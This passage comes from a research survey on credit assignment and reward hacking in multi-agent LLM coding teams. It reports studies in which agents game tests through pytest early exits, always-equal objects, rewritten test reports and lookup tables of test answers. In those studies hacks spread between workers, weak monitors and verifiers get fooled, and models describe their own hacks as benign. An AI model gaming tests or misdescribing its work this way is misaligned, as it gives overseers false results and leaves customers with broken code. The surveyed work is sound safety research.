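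Their own method, C3, replaces a message instead of deleting it. The system returns to the point in a recorded run where an agent wrote a message and samples several alternatives from the same agent. It inserts each one and lets the rest of the team continue to the end, usually more than once. Each alternative's credit is its average result minus the average result of the others:

Âⱼ = Q̂ⱼ − b₋ⱼ

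Suppose C3 samples four versions of the orchestrator's instruction to worker C, and the program passes its tests in 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% of the continuations. Each version's credit is its pass rate minus the average of the other three, so the best version gets 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 and the worst gets 0 − 0.67 = −0.67. If the best version is "make the visible tests pass", training reinforces that instruction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in general terms, writing that C3 is "exact for the terminal reward it is given".

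C3 also requires the record to contain everything that affects the rest of the run. In the billing job, that includes the files on disk and the results of every command. If a worker changed an outside database that the system can't restore, the guarantee no longer applies.

Chen and colleagues trained two agents based on the small model Qwen3-4B, one to plan and one to write the graded solution. On MATH500, the pair scored 82.8% when trained with C3, 74.5% with a method that gives every message in a run the same credit, and 69.3% with a learned model that predicts each decision's value. Each figure is an average of five training runs, with answers limited to 512 tokens. On the easier benchmarks, C3 had almost no advantage over the better of the other two methods, and the two tied at 93.4% on GSM8K.

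These results come from two agents, and credit became much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations at the first message into two halves and measured how closely the halves agreed in ranking the alternatives. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. It was 0.28 for the team most like an orchestrator with workers, which had a planner, two parallel solvers and an agent that combined their work. The main reason is that the first message in a long chain has little effect on the final answer, so there is hardly any difference between the alternatives to detect.

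That may partly explain why credit for single messages is rare. Of the 84 works in the collection behind Zhang's survey, 23 assign rewards or credit to whole agents and only two to messages. Of those two, only C3 estimates what would have happened with a different message.

SHARP, which *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces, trains an orchestrator and its workers together as one shared model. Each agent's reward combines the team's success, its own contribution and the validity of its tool calls. The paper presents the contribution as a Shapley value but, to save computation, calculates something simpler:

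creditₘ = R(τ) − R(τ without m)

SHARP's contribution term is a difference reward, so if A's honest code and C's lookup table both pass, each worker gets zero, whereas a true Shapley value would give each one half.

The orchestrator's own contribution is the average of its workers' positive credits, multiplied by a constant. This discourages it from adding unneeded workers, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. If an answer depends on all three workers, their average credit is 1, and adding seven idle workers lowers it to 0.3. But the average also falls if the orchestrator assigns a second worker to duplicate an important part as a safeguard, because the answer no longer depends on either worker alone.

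SHARP averaged 32.56 on four sets of research and web questions, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, the best competing method. Most of the gain came from two of the four sets, and on one, FRAMES, the scores were nearly equal (37.29 and 37.10). The share of worker calls that harmed the result fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share that helped rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. Over 80% of calls therefore had no measured effect, and the paper suggests that many may be redundant or neutral. A difference reward of zero can't distinguish an idle worker from a good one whose work another worker duplicated.

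Dr. MAS addresses unstable training. GRPO, a common training method, measures each attempt's reward in standard deviations above or below the average for the same task. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, use a separate average μₖ and standard deviation σₖ for each agent k, taken only from the steps at which that agent acted:

Aₖ = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

Suppose six of ten attempts succeed. Worker C acts once in each of five attempts, and only one of those succeeds. If attempts are scored in standard deviations from the team's average of 0.6, C's success counts +0.8 and each of its four failures −1.2. Training would mostly push C away from whatever it did, even if the orchestrator only called on C when the job was already going badly. If C's five attempts are scored the same way against their own average of 0.2, the success counts +2 and each failure −0.5, so the scores sum to zero.

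Dr. MAS doesn't divide credit among agents, because each one still receives the same team reward R. An idle worker therefore benefits whenever the team succeeds and R is above that worker's average reward. Feng and colleagues report relative gains over ordinary GRPO of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search. The search figure depends heavily on one of four comparisons. In that comparison, the team trained with ordinary GRPO learned to stop calling its search agent and averaged 28.0, compared with 43.8 for Dr. MAS. The other three gains were between about 1 and 2.4 points.

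### An experiment with a weak monitor

These methods are all designed to improve task scores, and their main tests use mathematics or factual questions with known answers. Testing whether the credit rule affects hacking requires a score that agents can game and a separate measure of the truth. Park set up such a test in *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a solo project for a Stanford course.

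Three agents based on Llama-3.1-8B discussed programming problems in a chat that their prompt described as private, then submitted code. A smaller monitor model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the chat and the code and gave a score from 0 to 1, which served as the training reward. The monitor had no access to the tests, which Park ran separately and kept out of training. The monitor's score minus the true pass rate therefore shows how much the reward was inflated.

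Park compared three rules. Under the shared rule, every agent received the monitor's full score. Under individual grading, the monitor also graded each agent. The counterfactual rule, based on an older method called COMA, resampled one agent's contribution, held the others fixed and credited the agent with the change in the monitor's score. The table shows averages over five training runs on 50 problems the agents had not seen in training, with standard errors for the overpayment.

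| Team and rule | True pass rate | Monitor's score | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Three agents, shared score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Three agents, individual grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Three agents, counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

Individual grades didn't help, since they came from the same easily fooled monitor. Counterfactual credit almost eliminated the excess reward to hackers, which is surprising if dividing a gameable score exactly gives them full credit for inflating it.

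The two findings are compatible if most of the excess credit went to qualities that any contribution from the same model would have. The monitor gave failing code 0.61 on average, not much less than the 0.73 it gave passing code, and it praised teamwork and presentation in its written reasons. A resampled contribution would probably be just as well presented and get the same praise, so subtracting its score would cancel the credit for presentation and leave a difference that depends more on correctness. The subtraction would not remove credit for a trick that the replacement didn't repeat. If C wrote a lookup table and its resampled version was an honest failure, C would still get full credit for the difference. Park didn't test this explanation and leaves planting a deliberately adversarial agent to future work.

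The way the rule uses credit in training is also a problem. As Park describes it, each agent's credit is multiplied by an advantage that the whole team shares. If an agent lowered the monitor's score in a below-average attempt, its credit and the shared advantage would both be negative. Their product would be positive, so training would reinforce the harmful contribution. Unless the code differs from this description, the rule isn't a clean test of counterfactual credit.

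The result is worth replicating but can't yet support a design decision, because it comes from a coursework project that tested one pair of models on one type of task. The project also found a difference between private and openly monitored chats that looked clear after 120 training steps but did not hold up after 240 steps with more runs.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Once a team is in use, dividing credit and blame usually means finding which worker caused a failed run, so that the orchestrator or a developer can correct it. Research on automating this began with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. A model reads the log of a failed run and identifies the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive error.

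An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one gets the blame under the benchmark's rule. Suppose B misreads a discount rule and C then submits its lookup table, and either error alone would make the bills wrong. Correcting B's step and everything after it would make the run succeed, but correcting only C's would not, so B gets all the blame. If C's message had come first in the log, C would get it all. When workers run in parallel, that order may depend only on which worker finished first.

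Human experts also found the task hard. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labeling the 184 runs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Among the three automated methods tested in the original paper, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the responsible step.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest step accuracy published in 2026. One model turns the log into a graph, adding a link wherever a later part reused faulty work from an earlier one. Another model starts from a suspicious part and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier part only after confirming in the log that the error came from there. This guards against blaming a worker just because the problem first became visible in its output.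 The table compares this method with reading the log directly and with CHIEF, another graph-based method. None of the methods had access to the correct answer.

| Method and model | Generated systems: agent (%) | Generated systems: step (%) | Hand-built system: agent (%) | Hand-built system: step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Log step by step, Claude Opus 5 | 54.4 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 25.9 |
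| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| Adaptive influence graph, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

*StepFinder* (2026) notes that the benchmark is small, with 126 runs of generated systems and 58 of the hand-built one. CHIEF's lead in naming the responsible agent on the hand-built system is five runs. When Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF with Opus 5, its accuracy there was only 51.7%.

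Who&When Pro is much larger. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders inserted one controlled error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. This makes the cause of each failure far more certain than a human label can. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that the task has become nearly too easy on single-agent runs, so it tests only the 1,750 text-only runs with several agents. Even on these runs, a method could find the error without diagnosing the failure, because the benchmark's files contain data that reveal where the builders inserted it. *BLADE* (2026) removes those data before testing. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the runs have more than one acceptable answer.

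Shortcuts can also come from the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Most of those failures were runs in which a single agent gave up, and the labels by convention marked the step where it did so. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and could confirm for only 66 of them that a particular step had made success impossible. Always naming the last step did little better than chance on those 66. They propose reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores a run's content. The methods they tested did no better than such a rule on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

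### What a named culprit is worth

With an agent accuracy of 71.2%, an orchestrator that penalised the named agent after every failure would penalise the wrong one about 29% of the time, and about 36% of the time on the hand-built system. These error rates may be acceptable for prompting a second look at a worker's output, but they are too high for removing a worker after one failure.

Keeping a record over many failures helps identify the least reliable worker, but much of the blame can still be misplaced. Suppose C caused 60 of 100 failures and A and B caused 20 each. The method identifies the right worker 71% of the time and otherwise picks evenly between the other two. On average, it would attribute 48 failures to C and 26 each to A and B. The record would correctly show that C caused the most failures, but nearly half of those attributed to A would be someone else's. If the method's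 mistakes weren't random and tended to fall on whichever worker reported a problem, a longer record would only make the orchestrator more confident in the wrong answer.

Looking for a single culprit may be a mistake. *CatchBench* (2026) describes 148 agent runs in which people marked 841 errors, an average of more than five per run. Correctly naming the worker at fault also doesn't explain why the error happened. B's misreading and C's lookup table can both be decisive errors, but B needs a clearer instruction, while C needs tests that it can't read. Who&When Pro sorts its errors into 18 types, grouped under perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. It has no group for gaming the score, so accuracy on the benchmark may not carry over to hacked work.

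Attribution also begins only after somebody knows the run has failed. C's lookup table passes every test, so the orchestrator records a success and has no reason to trace a fault to any worker. The first sign of trouble may be a customer's complaint about a wrong bill, long after the team has moved on.

Once the orchestrator suspects a worker, it can check the suspicion before acting on it. As in C3, it can return to the point where C submitted its code, substitute another version and rerun the rest of the job. The comparison needs a better test than the visible ones C gamed, because a genuine conversion that failed one of those would look worse than C's lookup table.

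## What happens to a team when one worker has learned to hack?

An orchestrator that accepts C's lookup table has no reason to keep it away from the other workers. Coding teams often store accepted work in a shared folder or memory, and A and B may use C's code as a model for their next job. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University tested whether hacking spreads this way. They trained small models to hack, put them in teams with models that hadn't been trained to hack, and counted how often those models started hacking too.

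### How the researchers confirmed a hack

The agents solved competitive-programming problems in Python. An agent submitted a program, plus any extra files it wanted, and pytest, a common testing tool, ran the program on up to ten tests. This was the lenient evaluator. Because pytest runs the agent's code and loads its extra files, a submission can interfere with the testing itself. Hu and colleagues looked for three known tricks:

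- early exit, which ends the test run with a signal of success before any failure goes on record;
- an always-equal object, which counts as a match for whatever answer the test expects;
- report rewriting, in which an extra configuration file turns failed tests into passed ones.

A second, strict evaluator runs the program on the same inputs in a separate process without pytest and compares its output, as text, with the right answer, so none of the three tricks works on it.

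A submission counted as a confirmed hack only if a detector found one of the tricks in its code, it passed the lenient evaluator, and it failed the strict one. Neither detection nor a strict failure is enough alone, because a trick may sit in the code without running, and legitimate code can fail for unrelated reasons. The researchers read 400 confirmed hacks and agreed with every label.

That check covers false alarms but not missed hacks, and the study's definition of a hack is narrow. It would miss C's lookup table, because the strict evaluator uses the same inputs. Some of the trained models did memorise test answers like this, but the study did not count those cases, or cases where a worker copied a trick but also solved the problem.

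### Training the first hacker

Hu and colleagues wanted workers that had learned to hack during training and would do it without being told to. They took four open-weight models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and trained them in three stages.

Each model first read about 47,000 synthetic documents, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, that conveyed facts about reward hacking and the three tricks. The documents presented the tricks as misaligned behaviour that worries developers. The model then trained on 50,000 ordinary conversations, after the researchers had filtered out any that mentioned the tricks. Last came 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard programming problems, with this reward:

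reward = 4 × (lenient pass) × (complete reasoning section) + format score

The first two terms in brackets are 1 or 0, and the format score runs from 0 to 1. A well-formatted hack therefore received the full 5 points, and the strict evaluator did not affect the reward. All four models learned to hack, although the synthetic documents they had read all condemned it. The models had learned from those documents how the hacks worked, and the reward then reinforced using them.

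In a parallel experiment, the researchers described the tricks in the prompt instead of using the documents. Adding an instruction not to use the tricks delayed the hacking and modestly reduced it, but every model still learned to hack.

Two of the models trained on documents became the source workers for the team experiments. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mainly rewrote test reports. Gemma-3-12B mainly used early exit, and its solution was often just the exit command.

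### Spread through code, memory and plans

In the simplest test, Hu and colleagues gave a clean worker, one without the hacking training, three, five or ten of a source's passing submissions for other problems. The prompt introduced these as earlier team solutions that had passed the automated grader. The worker then made one attempt at a new problem. The researchers repeated this for fourteen models on 163 problems, three times each.

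The other experiments varied how the worker encountered the hack. In the feedback experiment, a worker whose first attempt failed saw the test output and could revise its code for up to eight rounds. In the shared-memory experiment, the source and worker solved the same twelve problems in parallel, and the worker could read all earlier submissions and their results. In the planning experiment, the source wrote a plan in words, without code. The worker had up to sixteen attempts to implement it, and the source revised the plan after each failure.

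The table shows the percentage of confirmed hacks with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the source. The first and third columns are percentages of submissions. The second is a percentage of jobs whose first attempt failed, and the fourth is a percentage of problems. In those two columns, a job or problem counts as hacked if any round or attempt contains a hack. Percentages can therefore be compared within a column but not across a row.

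| Clean worker | Shared code, ten references (%) | Feedback, ten references (%) | Shared memory (%) | Plans, revised after failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 | 28.7 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 36.7 | 4.3 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 | 14.0 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 8.7 | 16.0 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4 | 59.9 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
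| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 0.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.4 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 | 0.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 40.9 |

A 14-billion-parameter model got some of the strongest commercial models to hack, and more examples usually raised the rate. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 51.5% with three examples to 84.9% with ten. Gemma's early exits spread much less, with no rate above 28.0% in the same test. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because a configuration file looks like part of the team's test equipment, while a bare exit command has no visible connection to the problem.

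Under that explanation, a worker may also have acted in good faith. The prompt did not forbid hacking, and a worker might have copied the file because the team's successful solutions all seemed to have one, then tried and failed to solve a hard problem. The three-part test can't distinguish that from deliberate cheating, though the bills would be just as wrong in either case.

A low rate can mean that a worker is unwilling to hack or that it is unable to. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so inability probably doesn't explain its 0.4% rate. But when its first attempt failed, it went on to hack in about a quarter of jobs, which a test of first attempts alone would have missed. Claude Opus 4.7's lower rate with feedback doesn't mean that feedback made it more honest, because that test included only jobs in which the first attempt failed, and most of its first attempts had passed by hacking. The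 feedback rates also varied a lot between repetitions, by more than 15 percentage points for some models.

The workers ranked differently when they were given plans instead of examples. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B never copied a hack from ten examples but hacked on about 40% of the problems when a plan called for it. Although the source had trained only as a programmer, about 72% of its plans called for a hack. When the clean version of the same model wrote the plans, no worker hacked on more than 1.0% of the problems. An orchestrator that has learned to hack could therefore get hacked code from workers that behave well in every solo test. The researchers left GPT-5.5 out of this experiment because filters in OpenAI's service blocked it at scale.

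In two further controls, sources were trained on the documents alone or with reinforcement learning alone. Both groups rarely hacked, and workers that read their code hacked at most 2.1% of the time. Gemma with neither kind of training, but with an instruction to hack and to encourage others to do so, spread early exits about as widely as the trained Gemma did. The workers' behavior depended on the code they read, however the source had come to write it.

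### When a hack outlives its source

Hu and colleagues next removed the source after the first step. They used the first clean worker's passing submissions as references for a second worker, built on the same model, and so on for six workers, without filtering out hacks.

On the full set of problems, honest solutions gradually replaced the hacks. The researchers then restricted each chain to hard problems, defined as those its model solved in at most half of eight attempts when working alone. On these problems, several chains kept producing hacks long after the source of the hacks was gone. With early exits, Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains hacked more as they went on, whether each worker read three, five or ten references.

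Gemma's original submissions were often just an exit command, but the later Gemini workers placed the command inside normal-looking programs and added comments to justify it. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, found these justifications more frequent and more persuasive at later steps. When the researchers gave ten of the sixth worker's submissions to fresh workers, Qwen3-235B hacked 87.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% after reading Gemma's originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 14.7% to 83.2%, while GPT-5.5's reached only 1.4%.

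Difficulty had a similar effect on the single agents in Thaman's tests, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found the same for most of the five models it tested in text-based games. An agent that had hacked once tended to hack again when its memory persisted between games.

### The propagation factor

Whether a rare hack spreads depends on how readily workers copy it and how often they pass without it. Hu and colleagues combine the two in a single number. Let x be the fraction of hacks among the passing submissions that one worker hands on to the next, and let the next worker read k of them. If x is small, the chance that it sees one hack is about kx. It then hacks with probability θ₁, so about kxθ₁ of its attempts are hacks. Without a hack in view, it passes with probability u₀. The fraction of hacks in its own passing work is therefore about

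x_next ≈ R × x, where R = kθ₁ / u₀

The number R is the propagation factor. Above 1, a small fraction of hacks grows from worker to worker, and below 1 it shrinks.

Suppose each worker reads five submissions and copies a single hack 10% of the time, so kθ₁ is 0.5. On hard work, where honest attempts pass 25% of the time, R is 0.5/0.25 = 2. If 1% of the shared code is hacked, the next worker's share is about 2% and the one after that 4%. On easier work, where 80% of honest attempts pass, R is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the 1% falls to about 0.6% and then 0.4%. The workers are equally willing to hack in both cases, but the hack dies out on the easier work because more honest code dilutes it.

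The result assumes that each worker's references are independent random draws, with replacement, from the previous worker's passing submissions. It also assumes that a worker's response depends only on how many of its references are hacked, and that this relationship is the same all along the chain. It further assumes that workers never hack without a hacked reference and that some of their unhacked submissions pass.

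Real chains can break these assumptions. For example, the Gemini workers' excuses improved, which changed how persuasive each hack was. Luck also matters in a small team. If a worker makes ten attempts and each has a 5% chance of being a hack, there is a 60% chance that none is a hack and the chain ends, even if R is above 1. Another theorem in the paper gives conditions under which hacking almost certainly continues, one of which is that each worker makes enough attempts.

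An R below 1 gives no protection once hacks are common. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents adopt beliefs along an S-shaped curve, rarely at first and then much more readily. If hacking follows the same curve, a worker might copy 2% of the time after one hacked reference but 90% after five. With k = 5 and u₀ = 0.8, R would be only 0.125 and a lone hack would disappear. But a team whose shared folder was already full of hacks could keep hacking indefinitely.

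Hu and colleagues tested the theory by estimating R and comparing it with what happened in the chains. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the estimate was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) with comments justifying the hack and below 1 without them. Hacks multiplied in these chains as the comments became common. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set of problems, R was below 1 and the hacks died out.

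The researchers then mixed known correct solutions into the candidates for sharing. The formula predicted that hacks would start to decline once correct solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacking grew when none were added, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. These results fit the prediction well, though each condition had only three chains and the estimates behind the prediction came from the same set-up. In the hard case above, where R is 2, the same calculation gives a threshold of 20%.

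### Which worker gets the job, and whose code wins

A hacking worker can also affect a team that never copies it. Hu and colleagues had an orchestrator assign each problem to one of four workers: a hacking source, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. The orchestrator's goal was to get problems solved correctly at a low cost. It received each worker's pass rate on the lenient evaluator, earlier submissions, cost and size label. In a matched control, the clean version of the same small model replaced the source under the same name, size and cost.

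Several orchestrators gave the hacking worker more jobs than they gave an otherwise identical worker that didn't hack. Some still did so when the researchers removed the sizes and costs and asked only for correct solutions. These orchestrators could read the hacked code, but they relied on a pass rate that the hacking had inflated. If the team also shares its code, each extra job given to the hacking worker adds another hack for the other workers to read.

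An orchestrator can give several workers the same job and merge the results instead of choosing one worker in advance. One experiment used a source and three clean workers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Another model received all four candidates, unnamed but with their test results, and wrote the final version. The analysis covered problems where the source's candidate had passed.

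When at least one clean candidate had also passed, the final version was a hack less than 1% of the time, whichever model did the merging. When no clean candidate had passed, the rate depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack in 23.1% of cases with Qwen's report rewriting and 42.7% with Gemma's early exits. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 34.5% and 12.8%, respectively, while several other models never did. The spacing of the published percentages suggests that the group without a clean pass included only about 13 problems for Qwen and 32 for Gemma, so the rates for that group are rough.

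Merging worked well when an honest alternative was available, but there may not be one on the hardest problems, where hacks are also most likely to spread.

### Reviewing the code before delivery

The study tested two kinds of code review, both with the hacking Qwen model as planner. In self-review, the worker had to check before submitting whether its code solved the problem or only passed the tests. This lowered the hacking rate for every worker tested, but most still hacked sometimes.

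A worker may misjudge its own hacks. Hu and colleagues questioned one Qwen model after training it with a prompt that condemned hacking. The model still recognised the tricks as hacks when asked about them in general terms, but it often described them as a way of preventing reward hacking when asked about using them itself.

The second kind of review used a separate verifier that read each submission and accepted or rejected it. Verifiers blocked most hacks, but most verifiers let more through when the researchers added a line stating that all tests had passed. The line was true, but only because the hacks had made the tests pass. When verifiers saw this line, they were also generally more lenient towards hacks from closed-weight models, which developers offer only as a service, than towards those from open-weight models.

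The researchers also sent the verifiers' rejections back to the team as feedback, pairing thirteen models as workers with the same thirteen as verifiers. Every verifier reduced the share of delivered hacks, and several reduced it to zero or nearly zero. But even the verifiers that caught almost every hack rejected some solutions that the researchers had confirmed as genuine.

In the theory, those false rejects matter for the spread of hacking as well as for the cost of good work. If a verifier accepts a fraction a_H of hacks and a fraction a_N of other passing work before the team shares it, the propagation factor becomes

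R_gate = R × a_H / a_N

In the hard case, where R = 2, a verifier that accepts 30% of hacks and 90% of other work lowers R to 0.67, and hacking dies out. If the verifier still accepts 30% of hacks but only 50% of other work, R falls only to 1.2 and hacking still grows, because the verifier rejects more of the good code that would have diluted the hacks. The study did not test this prediction in a chain, since it tried code review only on hacks that came from plans.

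### Does it happen without a trained hacker?

The findings so far cover three tricks in one testing tool, programming problems, and sources that the researchers had deliberately trained. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) replaced the trained sources with released models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without training them further. He ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agent sessions, using problems from ImpossibleBench. Each problem had one faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, and agents had instructions to report the test and not to special-case its input.

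When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. This rose to 94% after they read a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. The result supports the main claim of Hu and colleagues with different models, a different kind of hack and an explicit rule against it. However, the conditions favoured cheating because no honest solution could pass. This means that u₀ in the propagation factor was zero, and there were no honest passing solutions to dilute the hacks.

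Agents also sometimes cheated without an example to copy. One sentence in the instructions, stating that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Without that sentence, and with an empty record of teammates' work, 4 of 68 cheated. An ordinary line in the instructions can therefore invalidate the theory's assumption that workers never hack unprompted.

The two studies differ on which models are vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat most and GPT-5.5 hardly at all. Vaid found that every OpenAI model copied it, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. No model was a target in both studies, and the cheats and instructions differed, so a worker's developer is a poor guide to how it will behave.

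Rejecting a hack did not stop it from spreading. Vaid had an AI reviewer judge submissions before they entered the team's record, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 workers who then read the record cheated, nearly all after seeing a cheat marked "rejected". In another experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The code of a rejected hack still shows other workers how to pass, so an orchestrator that rejects C's lookup table should probably also remove it from the shared record, although Vaid did not test removal.

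Warnings helped most when they came early. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. A similar note in the record itself, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found a related problem outside programming. In three-player games that set self-interest against the common good, agents became more antisocial as they played, and repeating their original instructions often made this worse.

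Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The habit lasted only while the earlier cheat remained in the agent's context. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Replacing a worker with a new copy of the same model may therefore help if the worker picked up the hack from its teammates and the copy doesn't inherit their code.

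### Teams with a faulty member

Researchers had earlier tested how well teams cope with a member that simply does bad work. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six team designs, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made the agent faulty either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

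Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams whose members all talk to each other, and 23.7% in chains where each agent passes its work to the next. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, and doesn't explain the difference. The ranking of the three team structures is more reliable than the exact figures because it was the same for both models and both methods.

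Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical team's advantage to a senior agent that compares several versions of the same subtask. In the billing job, each part goes to a single worker, so the orchestrator has nothing to compare. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) found the opposite ranking when the fault lay in communication, such as a message that never arrived. Flat teams beat hierarchical ones by 17.5% to 29.4% because the information could still reach the agents that needed it by a second route. In both studies, the better design had a backup for the part that failed.

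Several of Huang and colleagues' findings fit the later results on hacking. Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. Errors that looked like working code did more damage than broken syntax. In all six designs, a comment claiming that a bug had been fixed could get faulty code accepted, much as the comments in the Gemini chains helped early exits spread. Faulty agents that gave instructions also did slightly more harm than those that carried them out.

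Review also helped when Huang and colleagues told each agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector that corrected messages. A faulty programmer had lowered the three-agent chain's accuracy on programming problems from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0%.

Other studies report better results for large teams. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams withstand random failures better as they gain members and connections. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that networks of seven agents, six of them malicious, could still agree on school mathematics problems in most of the layouts tested.

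These findings may not carry over to hacking. Agents have no reason to adopt another agent's wrong answer to a sum, and they can work out the right one themselves. But a hack comes with a passing score, which gives a worker struggling with its own part a reason to copy it, and each extra connection is another way for the hack to reach that worker.

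## How well do orchestrators judge their workers?

An orchestrator that accepts C's lookup table either received nothing that would reveal the shortcut, misread the evidence, or recognised the shortcut and accepted the work anyway. The remedy depends on which of these happened. A fuller record won't help if the orchestrator already knows about the lookup table, and even a more capable model can't spot something its workers never report.

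The main studies of these failures used workers that were honest, followed planted instructions or performed badly, but none that had learned to hack. The results are therefore evidence of how orchestrators treat bad work in general, and only indirect evidence of how they treat gamed work.

### What reaches the orchestrator

Workers usually return only a summary, which keeps the orchestrator's context clear. But in a Claude Code session described in *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), the orchestrator suggested checking on four workers that were restructuring a program. The tool it used copied one worker's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, into the orchestrator's context. A second check did the same.

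The text then stayed in the context for every later turn. Garg says he believes, but has not measured, that such clutter also makes it harder for a model to pick out what matters, even when the context has plenty of room left. He responded with a standing rule that the orchestrator must not fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question.

Reading summaries instead of full transcripts saves the orchestrator many tokens. Suppose each of the three workers on the billing job produces a 40,000-token transcript and a 400-token summary. The summaries total 1,200 tokens and the transcripts 120,000. With a hundred workers, the totals would be 40,000 and 4 million.

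But the summary also leaves out the evidence of a shortcut. C can truthfully report that the currency conversion is finished and passes all ten tests. The orchestrator would have to read the code, or the log entry showing that C opened the test file, to learn how C did it. In Thaman's tests, o3's copying from the grader's index file likewise appeared only in the log of its commands. Asking workers for honest summaries is therefore not enough, because an honest summary can still omit the method.

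Some workers' answers never reach the orchestrator. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares three harnesses, the programs that run the agents and pass messages between them. In each task, one of four workers had a risky goal and the other three served the user. The orchestrator could see a safer worker's answer in 65.6% of tasks under the OpenCode harness, 51.3% under Pi and 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when the harness had launched every worker the orchestrator asked for.

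Each harness ran a different set of models, so the models could also explain the difference. Under OpenClaw alone, GLM-5.2 received a safer answer in 61.0% of tasks and Minimax-M2.5 in 7.0%. Whatever the cause, an orchestrator that seems to have judged poorly, going by the final result, may have had nothing to compare the bad answer with.

### Combining the workers' results

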